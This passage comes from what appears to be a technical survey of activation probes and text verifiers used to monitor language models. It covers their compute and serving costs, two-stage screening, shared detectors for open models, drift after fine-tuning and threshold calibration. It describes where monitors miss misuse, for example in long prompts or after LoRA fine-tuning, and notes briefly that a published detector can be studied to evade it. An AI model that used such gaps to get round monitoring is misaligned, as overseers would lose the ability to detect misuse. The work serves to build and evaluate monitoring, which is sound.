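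Kramár and colleagues spent much more effort on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their training set had only 3,175 examples, but they trained each of their main designs 100 times from different random starting weights and kept the version that did best on validation data. They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, to test about 2,500 designs.

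Long prompts were the difficulty, because Gemini accepts about a million tokens and a probe trained on short prompts may miss an attack in a long one. The table gives some of the results. The weighted error combines false alarms and missed attacks, and it counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack.

| Monitor | Weighted error | Attacks missed in long prompts | Attacks missed over several turns |
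|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 6.2% | 99% | 63% |
| Attention probe, trained on short prompts | 3.5% | 88% | 36% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 2.4% | 1% | 29% |
| Rolling attention probe, trained on short prompts | 2.6% | 3% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a monitor | 2.0% | 6% | 14% |

Training on long prompts solved the problem but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The hidden states did not fit in the accelerators' memory, so the software had to keep moving them in and out. If each token's hidden state were 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, a single layer would produce about 8 GB of hidden states for a million-token prompt.

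The rolling probe avoids most of this training expense through a better design, although the search for that design took compute and researchers' time. The probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so it can still flag a short attack surrounded by harmless code.

The finished probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model monitor. Google used the findings when it deployed misuse probes in Gemini. At that scale, even an expensive development project could quickly recover its cost, but a small company couldn't justify the same effort for every model it tries.

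### Getting the signals out of the generator

Estimates of a probe's overhead usually assume that the hidden states are already available, but the serving software has to copy them at the right moment and keep them until the probe has finished. At two bytes per number, keeping every layer of Qwen3-8B for a 1,000-token answer would take about 295 MB, while one layer takes about 8 MB. The main difficulty is GPU memory during serving, which is much scarcer than disk space. McKenzie and colleagues stored 414 GB of data, including hidden states, on disk for less than $10 a month.

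Sadhu and colleagues report that their probe takes roughly zero milliseconds per case but note that this covers only the final dot product. They did not measure the resources needed to capture, store or move the hidden states. Spanioli and David (2026) measured several of these requirements in *GATEWATCH*. They ran 1,000 classifiers at once beside Gemma-2-9B on one A100 GPU, using vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models.

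The paper's own classifiers, called GateWatch probes, are short logical rules that take a few features from a sparse autoencoder as yes-or-no inputs. For example, a spam rule might flag a message that contains a promotional offer and whose last word isn't a personal name. The software computes only the features the rules use and keeps one or two bits for each between tokens.

The table shows how each kind of classifier affected the system when it read all 42 layers and every token. Cache space and throughput are percentages of their values with no classifiers. The last column is the increase in the 99th-percentile time per output token at eight requests a second.

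| 1,000 classifiers of each kind | Weights | Kept per request | Cache space | Throughput | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, hidden states stored first | 287 MiB | 588 KiB | 76.5% | 85.1% | not measured |
| Linear, scored layer by layer | 287 MiB | 3.9 KiB | 99.3% | 95.8% | 8.4% |
| Small neural networks | 4,594 MiB | 588 KiB | 68.5% | 81.3% | 23.7% |
| Linear on selected autoencoder features | 1,541 MiB | 439 KiB | 72.2% | 66.1% | 95.5% |
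| GateWatch | 27 MiB | 0.98 KiB | 99.8% | 97.1% | 5.5% |

The first two rows use the same linear probes, so the difference comes entirely from the software. The slower version stores the hidden states from all 42 layers and keeps their running average over tokens. That average contains 42 × 3,584 numbers, which at four bytes each is 588 KiB. But for a linear probe, the score of the average equals the average of the scores:

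w · (h₁ + h₂)/2 = (w · h₁ + w · h₂)/2

The faster version therefore scores each layer as the generator computes it and keeps only one running score per probe. A thousand scores take up 3.9 KiB. A neural network classifier isn't linear, so it has to keep the average hidden state instead. Storing the 42 layers' hidden states reduced throughput by 7.2 percent, not counting the time to run a classifier on them.

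GateWatch had the lowest overhead in the table, but simpler probes can have even less. A thousand linear probes on the last token at layer 20 needed 6.8 MiB of weights and reduced throughput to about 98 percent of normal. Over 24 classification tasks, linear probes of this kind averaged 83.8 percent accuracy, and GateWatch probes with at most five logic gates averaged 80.5 percent. The main reason to choose GateWatch is that a person can read its rules.

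In the cost measurements, only 48 of the 1,000 GateWatch classifiers were real, and the rest were synthetic copies that read different features. The linear probes and neural networks that read all 42 layers had random weights. The measurements therefore don't test accuracy, but they are a fair test of speed, since a multiplication takes the same time whatever the numbers are. They cover only one model on one GPU.

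### Text the generator didn't process

If the text came from another model, or if the provider discarded the hidden states after generating the answer, the monitored model must process the text before an internal detector can check it. Sadhu and colleagues count this as one extra pass, the same number that a PRM needs, but a pass through a larger model takes more computation. A monitored model with 70 billion parameters needs 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations to process 1,000 tokens, ten times as many as a 7-billion-parameter PRM. The internal detector then requires more resources both to prepare and to run.

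A provider that trains a probe for a newly discovered kind of misuse can run it on future traffic with little extra computation, but to search past traffic it must run the model on the archived conversations again. Saving the hidden states in advance would avoid this, but would take about 8 MB of storage per 1,000 tokens for each layer in the earlier example.

A probe can also need an extra pass through the model because of how the text is formatted. McKenzie and colleagues treat their probe's hidden states as needing no extra computation only when the probe reads the conversation exactly as the generator received it. Adding a question about the conversation before its text changes the later hidden states, so the model has to process the text again.

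### Screening with a probe and rereading with a larger model

A provider can combine the two kinds of detector by running a probe on everything and a text verifier only on the doubtful cases. If the verifier rereads a share r of the answers, the average cost per answer is

c_p + r × c_v

With the 7-billion-parameter PRM from the earlier example and r = 8 percent, this saves 92 percent of the cost of rereading everything, so the $2,000 detector breaks even after about 112 million checks instead of 103 million.

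McKenzie and colleagues tested this design by ranking conversations by the probe's score, sending those closest to the median to a text monitor, and averaging the two scores for those conversations. Sending 40 percent of conversations to a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B was as accurate as sending it all of them, and used two-fifths of the compute. Adding even a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter monitor, which was less accurate than the probe, improved the result, so the two must have made partly different errors. No combination was more accurate than running a prompted Llama 3.3 70B on every conversation.

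Choosing cases near the median suits the test sets, in which half the conversations were high-stakes. In live traffic, perhaps one conversation in a hundred is high-stakes, so the median conversation is clearly harmless and the text monitor would check easy cases. A provider would need another way to choose the doubtful range.

Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on validation data. The system accepts a request if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and otherwise sends it to Gemini 2.5 Flash. To choose the thresholds, they first send every request to Flash, then move requests to the probe, starting from the highest and lowest probe scores. At each step, they choose the end that adds less error per Flash call saved. Sometimes the error falls, because the probe correctly classifies some requests that Flash gets wrong.

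The resulting system had a lower weighted error than the probe or Flash alone, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Kramár and colleagues say that it can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. In one place they say the lowest-error setting sends 8 percent of requests to Flash, and in another about 3 percent. If every request cost the same, the system would cost about a twelfth or a thirty-third as much as Flash alone. The figure of a fiftieth may describe a cheaper setting that still beats Flash, or the requests sent to Flash may be shorter than average.

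A two-stage system can also make use of a less accurate probe. When McKenzie and colleagues allowed false alarms on only 1 percent of ordinary conversations, their best probe caught 43 percent of the high-stakes ones, and the best text monitor caught 55 percent. Neither would be accurate enough to block users on its own. As a first stage, however, the probe can run at a false-alarm rate of 20 to 40 percent and catch far more, because a false alarm only leads to a second reading. At least a fifth of the traffic then goes to the larger model, which limits the saving.

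Someone without access to the generator's internals could use a small text guard as the first stage. A guard with 0.6 billion parameters uses about 9 percent as much compute per token as a 7-billion-parameter verifier. If the guard sent 8 percent of the answers to the verifier, the two stages together would use about a sixth of the compute needed for the verifier to reread everything, and nobody would have to train a detector for each generator. But a small guard may have to send more answers to the verifier to be as accurate as a probe, since the probe in McKenzie and colleagues' tests outperformed monitors with 1 billion parameters.

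Neither arrangement helps when the first stage is confidently wrong, because the second stage never receives those cases. Sadhu and colleagues found a task on which this would happen often. They wrote pairs of rules and pairs of situations so that neither the rule nor the situation alone determined the answer. In one set, one rule lets a bank make simplified checks on dormant personal accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000, and the other rule swaps the limits. Simplified checks on a personal account holding $2,500 violate the first rule but not the second. For an institutional account with the same balance, the verdicts are reversed.

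The ready-made probes had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.54 on these cases, and a guard built to read a supplied policy scored 0.535. An 8-billion-parameter judge scored 0.507 when it had to answer with a single token. When the same judge could reason in writing before answering, it scored 0.849 on a subset of the cases. It got all four combinations right in 74 percent of the sets, compared with about 6 percent for guessing.

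For rules like these, a probe couldn't identify the doubtful cases, so a provider would have to send every case to a judge that reasons. If the judge writes 500 tokens about a 500-token case, it uses about twice as many operations as it would if it gave a verdict directly. It also has to produce those tokens one at a time, so the delay grows by much more than the compute.

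## Can trained detectors for open models be shared?

Everyone who downloads the same checkpoint of an open model gets the same weights, so a detector that one group trains for that checkpoint should work for all of them. The group pays the preparation cost F only once. If u users split this cost and each spends v on checking that the detector works on their own material, the cost per user is

F/u + v

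Suppose training a detector costs $2,000 (F) and each user's check costs $100 (v). A user who works alone pays $2,100, while 100 users who share a detector pay $120 each. With more than 20 users, each user's share of the training cost is less than the cost of their check, so adding users saves the others little.

Sharing a detector saves less work if training one takes few labels. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared probes on 19 kinds of internal signal. On Qwen3-8B, the stronger probes reached a useful AUROC with 128 to 256 labelled answers, and more labels helped only modestly, so someone who can label 200 answers may not need a shared probe. The argument for sharing is stronger when each label takes more work. For *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had a language model search the web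 for every name, date and citation in thousands of long answers, a method they describe as expensive.

### Published detectors

Shelmanov and colleagues released uncertainty heads for Mistral, Llama and Gemma 2 models, along with their code and training data. On Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, the weights take up 82.7 MB for *uhead_claim_Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct* (2025) and 37.5 MB for *uhead_claim_att_gemma-2-9b-it* (2025). An earlier head, *uqhead_Llama-2-7b-chat-hf*, takes up 1.43 GB.

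*SpanUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) provides detectors that mark doubtful passages in the answers of four Qwen3 models and Mistral-7B. *EU-Halt heads for microsoft/phi-4* (Dasgupta, Mondal and Chakrabarti, 2026) provides one for Microsoft's Phi-4. A user loads Phi-4 in the usual way, then attaches the detector by passing its Hugging Face address to one function.

| Release | Generators | What the detector learned from | Size of weights |
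|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty heads | Mistral, Llama and Gemma 2 models | GPT-4o's verdicts on claims | 37.5 MB for Gemma 2 9B, 82.7 MB for Llama 3.1 8B |
| SpanUQ | Qwen3-4B, 8B, 14B and 30B-A3B, Mistral-7B | Comparison of 20 sampled answers | 98 to 133 MB |
| EU-Halt | Phi-4 | Ordinary web text, without labels | About 218 MB |

The scores of these detectors measure different things. SpanUQ reports AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.94, but its labels come from comparing the generator's samples with one another, so a false statement that the generator repeats in every sample would probably count as certain. EU-Halt trains four small networks on different layers of Phi-4 and uses their disagreement as its score. The published test measured how well this score separates unfamiliar prompts from familiar ones, not false answers from true ones, and found an AUROC of 0.81. Dasgupta and colleagues rank it first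 among the signals they compared, but two of the others scored about 0.10 and would score about 0.90 if reversed, above EU-Halt's 0.81.

ReProbe is harder to reuse, and anyone who wants to use it should expect to train their own probe. In April 2026, Ni and colleagues' code repository contained commands for generating answers, labelling them and training a probe, but listed no releases. The example commands loaded a trained probe from one developer's Hugging Face account, with instructions for users to substitute their own path.

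Detectors also come out well after the models they read. The uncertainty head for Llama 3.1 appeared in March 2025, about eight months after the model. SpanUQ came out more than a year after Qwen3, and by then Srey and colleagues had already tested probes on the newer Qwen3.5-9B. Until a detector is published, a user who adopts a model at launch may have to train one or rely on a text verifier.

There is little evidence that these detectors are widely used. Hugging Face counted 50 downloads of the Phi-4 detector in one month in mid-2026. It counted 14 monthly downloads of a Mistral head, *uqhead_Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2_v2*, in early 2025, before Shelmanov and colleagues' paper came out. It doesn't track downloads of SpanUQ. Download counts don't show whether anyone runs these detectors in a product.

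### What a release has to specify

To run a text verifier, a user needs little more than its weights and instructions for formatting its input, but an internal detector also depends on how the user runs the generator.

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact checkpoint | A fine-tuned copy has hidden states of the same size, so the detector runs on it even if the scores are wrong. |
| Layer and numbering | Some software counts the token vectors before the first layer as layer 0, which shifts every later number by one. |
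| Token position | A probe for the last token of the prompt may fail on tokens in the answer. |
| Prompt template | Extra instructions or markers change the hidden states of all later tokens. |
| Numerical precision | Rounding the generator's weights changes its hidden states slightly. |
| Serving software | The software must expose the signals, and fast implementations of attention don't return attention weights. |
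| Training data and labels | The user needs to know which subjects, languages and kinds of error the detector has learned. |
| Direction and cut-off | A high score may mean either "reliable" or "doubtful", and a cut-off suits only some traffic. |
| Changes to the generator | Some detectors alter the model's weights and therefore its answers. |
| Licences | The detector and the generator can have different ones. |

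Chat templates are easy to overlook. They wrap each prompt in markers, so the last token that a probe reads may be a marker instead of a word. The templates for Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3 also include a date, which Alpman and Altun fixed at 26 July 2024 for all their prompts. Srey and colleagues found that probes were generally less accurate when the prompt asked for a one-sentence explanation with each answer, even though the models answered just as many questions correctly.

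A high score can mean opposite things for different generators. Dasgupta and colleagues warn that disagreement among their networks rises on unfamiliar prompts in some model families but falls in others, including the largest Llama models. They advise users to score about 50 familiar and 50 unfamiliar prompts before relying on the detector.

Obeso and colleagues' most accurate detectors modify the generator. Their plain linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.87 on long answers. Adding small trained adjustments to the generator's weights raised this to 0.90, but such adjustments can also change what the generator writes. On Llama-3.1-8B, a penalty for changing the token probabilities kept the outputs close to the original with almost the same accuracy (0.890 instead of 0.894), though anyone who installs such a detector is still running a slightly different model.

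The files need version numbers too. The Gemma 2 head's developers edited its configuration file 11 days after uploading the weights, so users who downloaded the head before and after the edit may have different settings. Some releases also depend on other downloads. *ProbeSAE* (2026) includes a toxicity probe for Gemma-2-2B, but the probe reads features from a sparse autoencoder whose base weights users must get elsewhere. A detector's licence can also differ from its model's. The Phi-4 detector is released under Apache 2.0, but Phi-4 keeps its own licence.

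A publisher could help users catch many setup errors by including a few example texts with the scores the detector should give them. A user who gets very different scores would know that the layer, template or checkpoint is wrong. The instructions for the Phi-4 detector include an example question about the founder of Quora, but no expected score.

### Quantised and fine-tuned copies

Many people change an open model before they use it. They may quantise it, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory, or fine-tune it on their own data. A common way to fine-tune is LoRA, which leaves each original weight matrix W in place and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

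W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights, while B and A together contain about 131,000 at a typical rank of 16. QLoRA trains the same kind of small matrices on top of a quantised model.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested whether probes still work after such changes. The study trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B for four tasks: recognising harmful requests, high-stakes requests, personal information, and unsafe requests among safe ones that resemble them. Each probe read the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, at one of six layers. Duan then applied the probes, without retraining them, to altered copies of both models.

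| Change to the generator | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost 0.05 or more | Probes that fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantisation | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
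| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Quantisation did the probes little harm, but fine-tuning often did a lot. Duan attributes the difference to quantisation being designed to keep each model's outputs the same, which tends to preserve its hidden states, whereas fine-tuning has no such constraint and can change them. The percentages cover 2,520 combinations of probe and altered model, but the fine-tuning results come from only eight distinct fine-tuned models, and fine-tuning on other data could give quite different figures.

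The losses also varied by task. Across all the changes, 57 percent of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05, compared with 36 percent of those for harmful requests, 21 percent for high-stakes requests and 8 percent for unsafe requests among lookalikes. The figure for personal information may partly reflect the fine-tuning data, since one of the three LoRA versions was trained to remove personal information from text.

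AUROC can also miss a problem that matters to users. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector d to every hidden state. A linear probe's total then changes by the same amount for every text:

w · (h + d) + b = w · h + b + w · d

The order of the texts stays the same, so the AUROC does too. But if a wrong step scored 2 and a right one −2 before the shift, and w · d is 3, they now score 5 and 1, and a detector with a cut-off at 0 would flag both. Users of a quantised copy should therefore check the cut-off, even though AUROC barely changes.

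Bakker and Louizos tested whether their angle-based probes perform better after a model is fine-tuned. They trained probes to recognise unsafe prompts in XSTest, the set of unsafe requests and safe lookalikes that Duan also used, and then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models to refuse harmful requests. The table shows how many AUROC points, out of 100, the probes lost across LoRA and QLoRA fine-tuning with 256 or 512 examples.

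| Probe | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Native probe on hidden states, one layer | 8.0 to 9.8 | 4.8 to 8.1 |
| Angles, one layer | 4.0 to 7.4 | 6.5 to 13.0 |
| Angles, six layers joined | 3.3 to 4.2 | 0.1 to 1.2 |

The six-layer angle probes clearly lost the least. The one-layer angle probes did worse than native probes in all four tests on the 7B model, so angles alone don't explain the advantage. Joining several layers may explain it, and testing a native probe on the same six layers would show whether it does. Quantisation alone lowered the native probes' scores by up to 3.6 points on the 3B model but by less than half a point on the 7B model.

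These probes compare each new text with anchor vectors computed by the original model. Recomputing the vectors with the fine-tuned model did not consistently help and sometimes made the six-layer probes worse. A publisher should therefore include the original vectors in the download.

The two projects got different results on XSTest. In Duan's repair tests, probes on this set had median losses of 0.1 to 1 point after fine-tuning, while Bakker and Louizos's native probes lost about 5 to 10 points. Both projects included Qwen2.5-7B, but their fine-tuning data and settings differed, so a publisher's figures for one fine-tuned copy are a poor guide to another.

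A damaged probe is often easy to repair. Duan ran unlabelled texts through the original and altered models, fitted a map from the new hidden states back to the old ones, and applied the frozen probe to the mapped states. Similar maps carry probes between unrelated models. Of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and this method fixed all of them by Duan's fairly lenient standard, which accepted either recovery of half the lost AUROC or a return to more than 0.70. The actual results were much better than the standard required. Probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15, and the repair returned them to between 0.853 and 0.861, about the same as their original 0.855. Maps fitted to randomly paired texts made the probes worse.

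Anyone who fine-tunes an open model still has the original, so this repair needs no labels and little compute. But users have to know that a probe needs repair, and Duan notes that the failure is invisible until someone retests the probe. To help users with many probes decide which to test first, he trained a model to predict which would fail. Retesting the 30 percent of probes that this model ranked most likely to fail found up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than choosing probes by the best simple lookup of past averages.

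### Setting the cut-off

A publisher can give every user the same detector weights but can't choose one cut-off that suits them all. To allow 5 percent false alarms, a user scores a set of harmless prompts and sets the cut-off just above the lowest 95 percent of the scores. About 5 percent of later harmless prompts from the same source will then exceed the cut-off, however good or bad the detector is.

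Alpman and Altun tested how a probe's false-alarm rate changes when the prompts come from a different source. They set a threshold that flagged 5 percent of the harmless prompts in a prompt-injection dataset, then applied it to the safe prompts in XSTest. The false-alarm rate rose to 31 percent for probes transferred from another model and 27 percent for probes trained on the model itself, so moving the probe between models was not the main cause of the increase. With a transferred probe, a service that received 10,000 such prompts a day would get about 3,100 false alarms instead of 500. XSTest is an extreme case because its safe prompts are written to resemble unsafe ones, and the increase would probably be smaller for ordinary traffic.

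Setting the cut-off on half of XSTest's 250 safe prompts brought the false-alarm rate on the other half back to about 5 percent. At that setting, transferred mean-shift probes caught 81 percent of the unsafe prompts and native ones caught 86 percent. Transferred logistic probes caught only 51 percent at the same false-alarm rate, so a user can't judge a detector by that rate alone.

The number of prompts determines how precise the cut-off is. With n prompts and a target rate p, the typical error in the rate is about

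√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a target false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the standard error is about 2 percentage points with 125 prompts and 0.7 with 1,000. The prompts need no detailed labels, but they must be harmless. If 1 percent of them are harmful and receive the highest scores, the cut-off will be too high, so the false-alarm rate will be about 4 percent instead of 5 and the detector will miss more harmful prompts. Measuring how many it misses also requires some harmful examples.

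### Errors and gaps that users inherit

A shared detector passes on the mistakes in its training labels to everyone who installs it. Obeso and colleagues measured how often their labels were wrong by inserting known errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages and running their labelling system on the result. It found 80.6 percent of the inserted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of the unchanged details. At these rates, if 200 of 1,000 such details were false, the system would flag about 161 false details and 126 true ones, so 44 percent of its "false" labels would be wrong. A detector can average out random mistakes, but if the labelling system tends to flag true details about obscure people, for example, every user's detector may learn to do the same.

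Training a detector privately doesn't avoid this problem. A user who labels answers with the same language model the publisher used gets similar errors. The many users of a public detector are more likely to notice a pattern in the errors and report it, but only if the publisher releases the labels or describes them well.

The training data may also differ from a user's own material. Srey and colleagues trained probes on seven sets of short questions and tested them on claims in long texts about subjects such as films, cities and inventions. They compared these ready-made probes with probes trained on 256 labelled claims from biographies and with methods that need no training. The best ready-made probes were broadly competitive with the best untrained methods. They were among the strongest methods on Qwen3-8B, but untrained methods were often as good or better on Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B.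 Some probes did little better than guessing on some subjects. Srey and colleagues call the ready-made probes reusable baselines, not detectors ready to deploy.

Their results also suggest that the detector that scores best on questions like its training questions may suit few users other than its publisher. Detectors that used raw hidden states and attention features did best on such questions but lost much of their lead on other datasets. Detectors that used simpler summaries, such as the highest token probabilities at each layer, kept more of their accuracy.

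Training on a wide range of long answers seems to help probes work on new kinds of questions. Obeso and colleagues' linear probe for Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.87 both on general factual questions like those in its training data and on medical questions, which were not in that data. It scored 0.86 on maths problems, which contain few names or dates to check. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones.

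People who want to evade a published detector can study it, so an operator who expects deliberate attacks shouldn't rely on it alone.

### Sharing a text verifier, labels or code instead

A shared text verifier avoids most of the version problems, since users can quantise or fine-tune their generators without affecting it. Its developers can also spread their costs across users of every model, not just users of a single checkpoint.

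The verifier may still be used on text unlike its training data, and its users have to set cut-offs in the same way. Alpman and Altun compared their transferred probes with two small text classifiers on 100 harmless prompts that contained words typical of attacks. The classifiers wrongly flagged 22 and 43 percent of these prompts, and the probe flagged none. Adding 100 harmless words to attacks lowered the share that one classifier caught by 84 percentage points, compared with 3 for the probe. The comparison shows that text detectors can depend on superficial cues, but it doesn't show that probes are generally better, because these classifiers were far smaller than a modern guard model.

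A group can also publish an internal detector together with the model it reads, so that the pair works as a text verifier. Obeso and colleagues trained a detector for each of five models and ran the other models' answers through it. The AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the detector's score on its own model's answers, and detectors on larger models did better. Users don't have to match detector and model versions, because the reading model never changes, but they have to run a second language model on every answer.

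If labelled answers are shared, each user can train a probe on them for their own model. Obeso and colleagues tested this with Mistral-Small-24B. A probe for Mistral trained on labelled answers from Llama-3.1-8B scored within 0.02 AUROC of one trained on Mistral's own labelled answers. They released their datasets so that others could avoid the cost of labelling.

Labels about facts are the easiest to reuse, since a made-up citation is false whichever model reads it. SpanUQ's labels describe how consistently a generator answers, so they may be wrong for another generator. Older answers may also lack the kinds of mistakes that newer models make. But labelled text solves the problem of fine-tuned copies, because users can train a probe on the copy they run. They can also correct bad labels or add examples from their own field, which they can't do with weights alone.

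Sharing only the training code saves less work, because each user still has to produce labels. In Ni and colleagues' example for Qwen3-1.7B, generating answers to 819 school maths problems takes about 30 minutes, labelling them with DeepSeek takes 30 minutes to an hour, and training takes several hours. A user with shared labels could skip the first two steps. A group that trained its detector on private conversations may be unable to publish them, and would then have to choose between sharing weights and sharing code.
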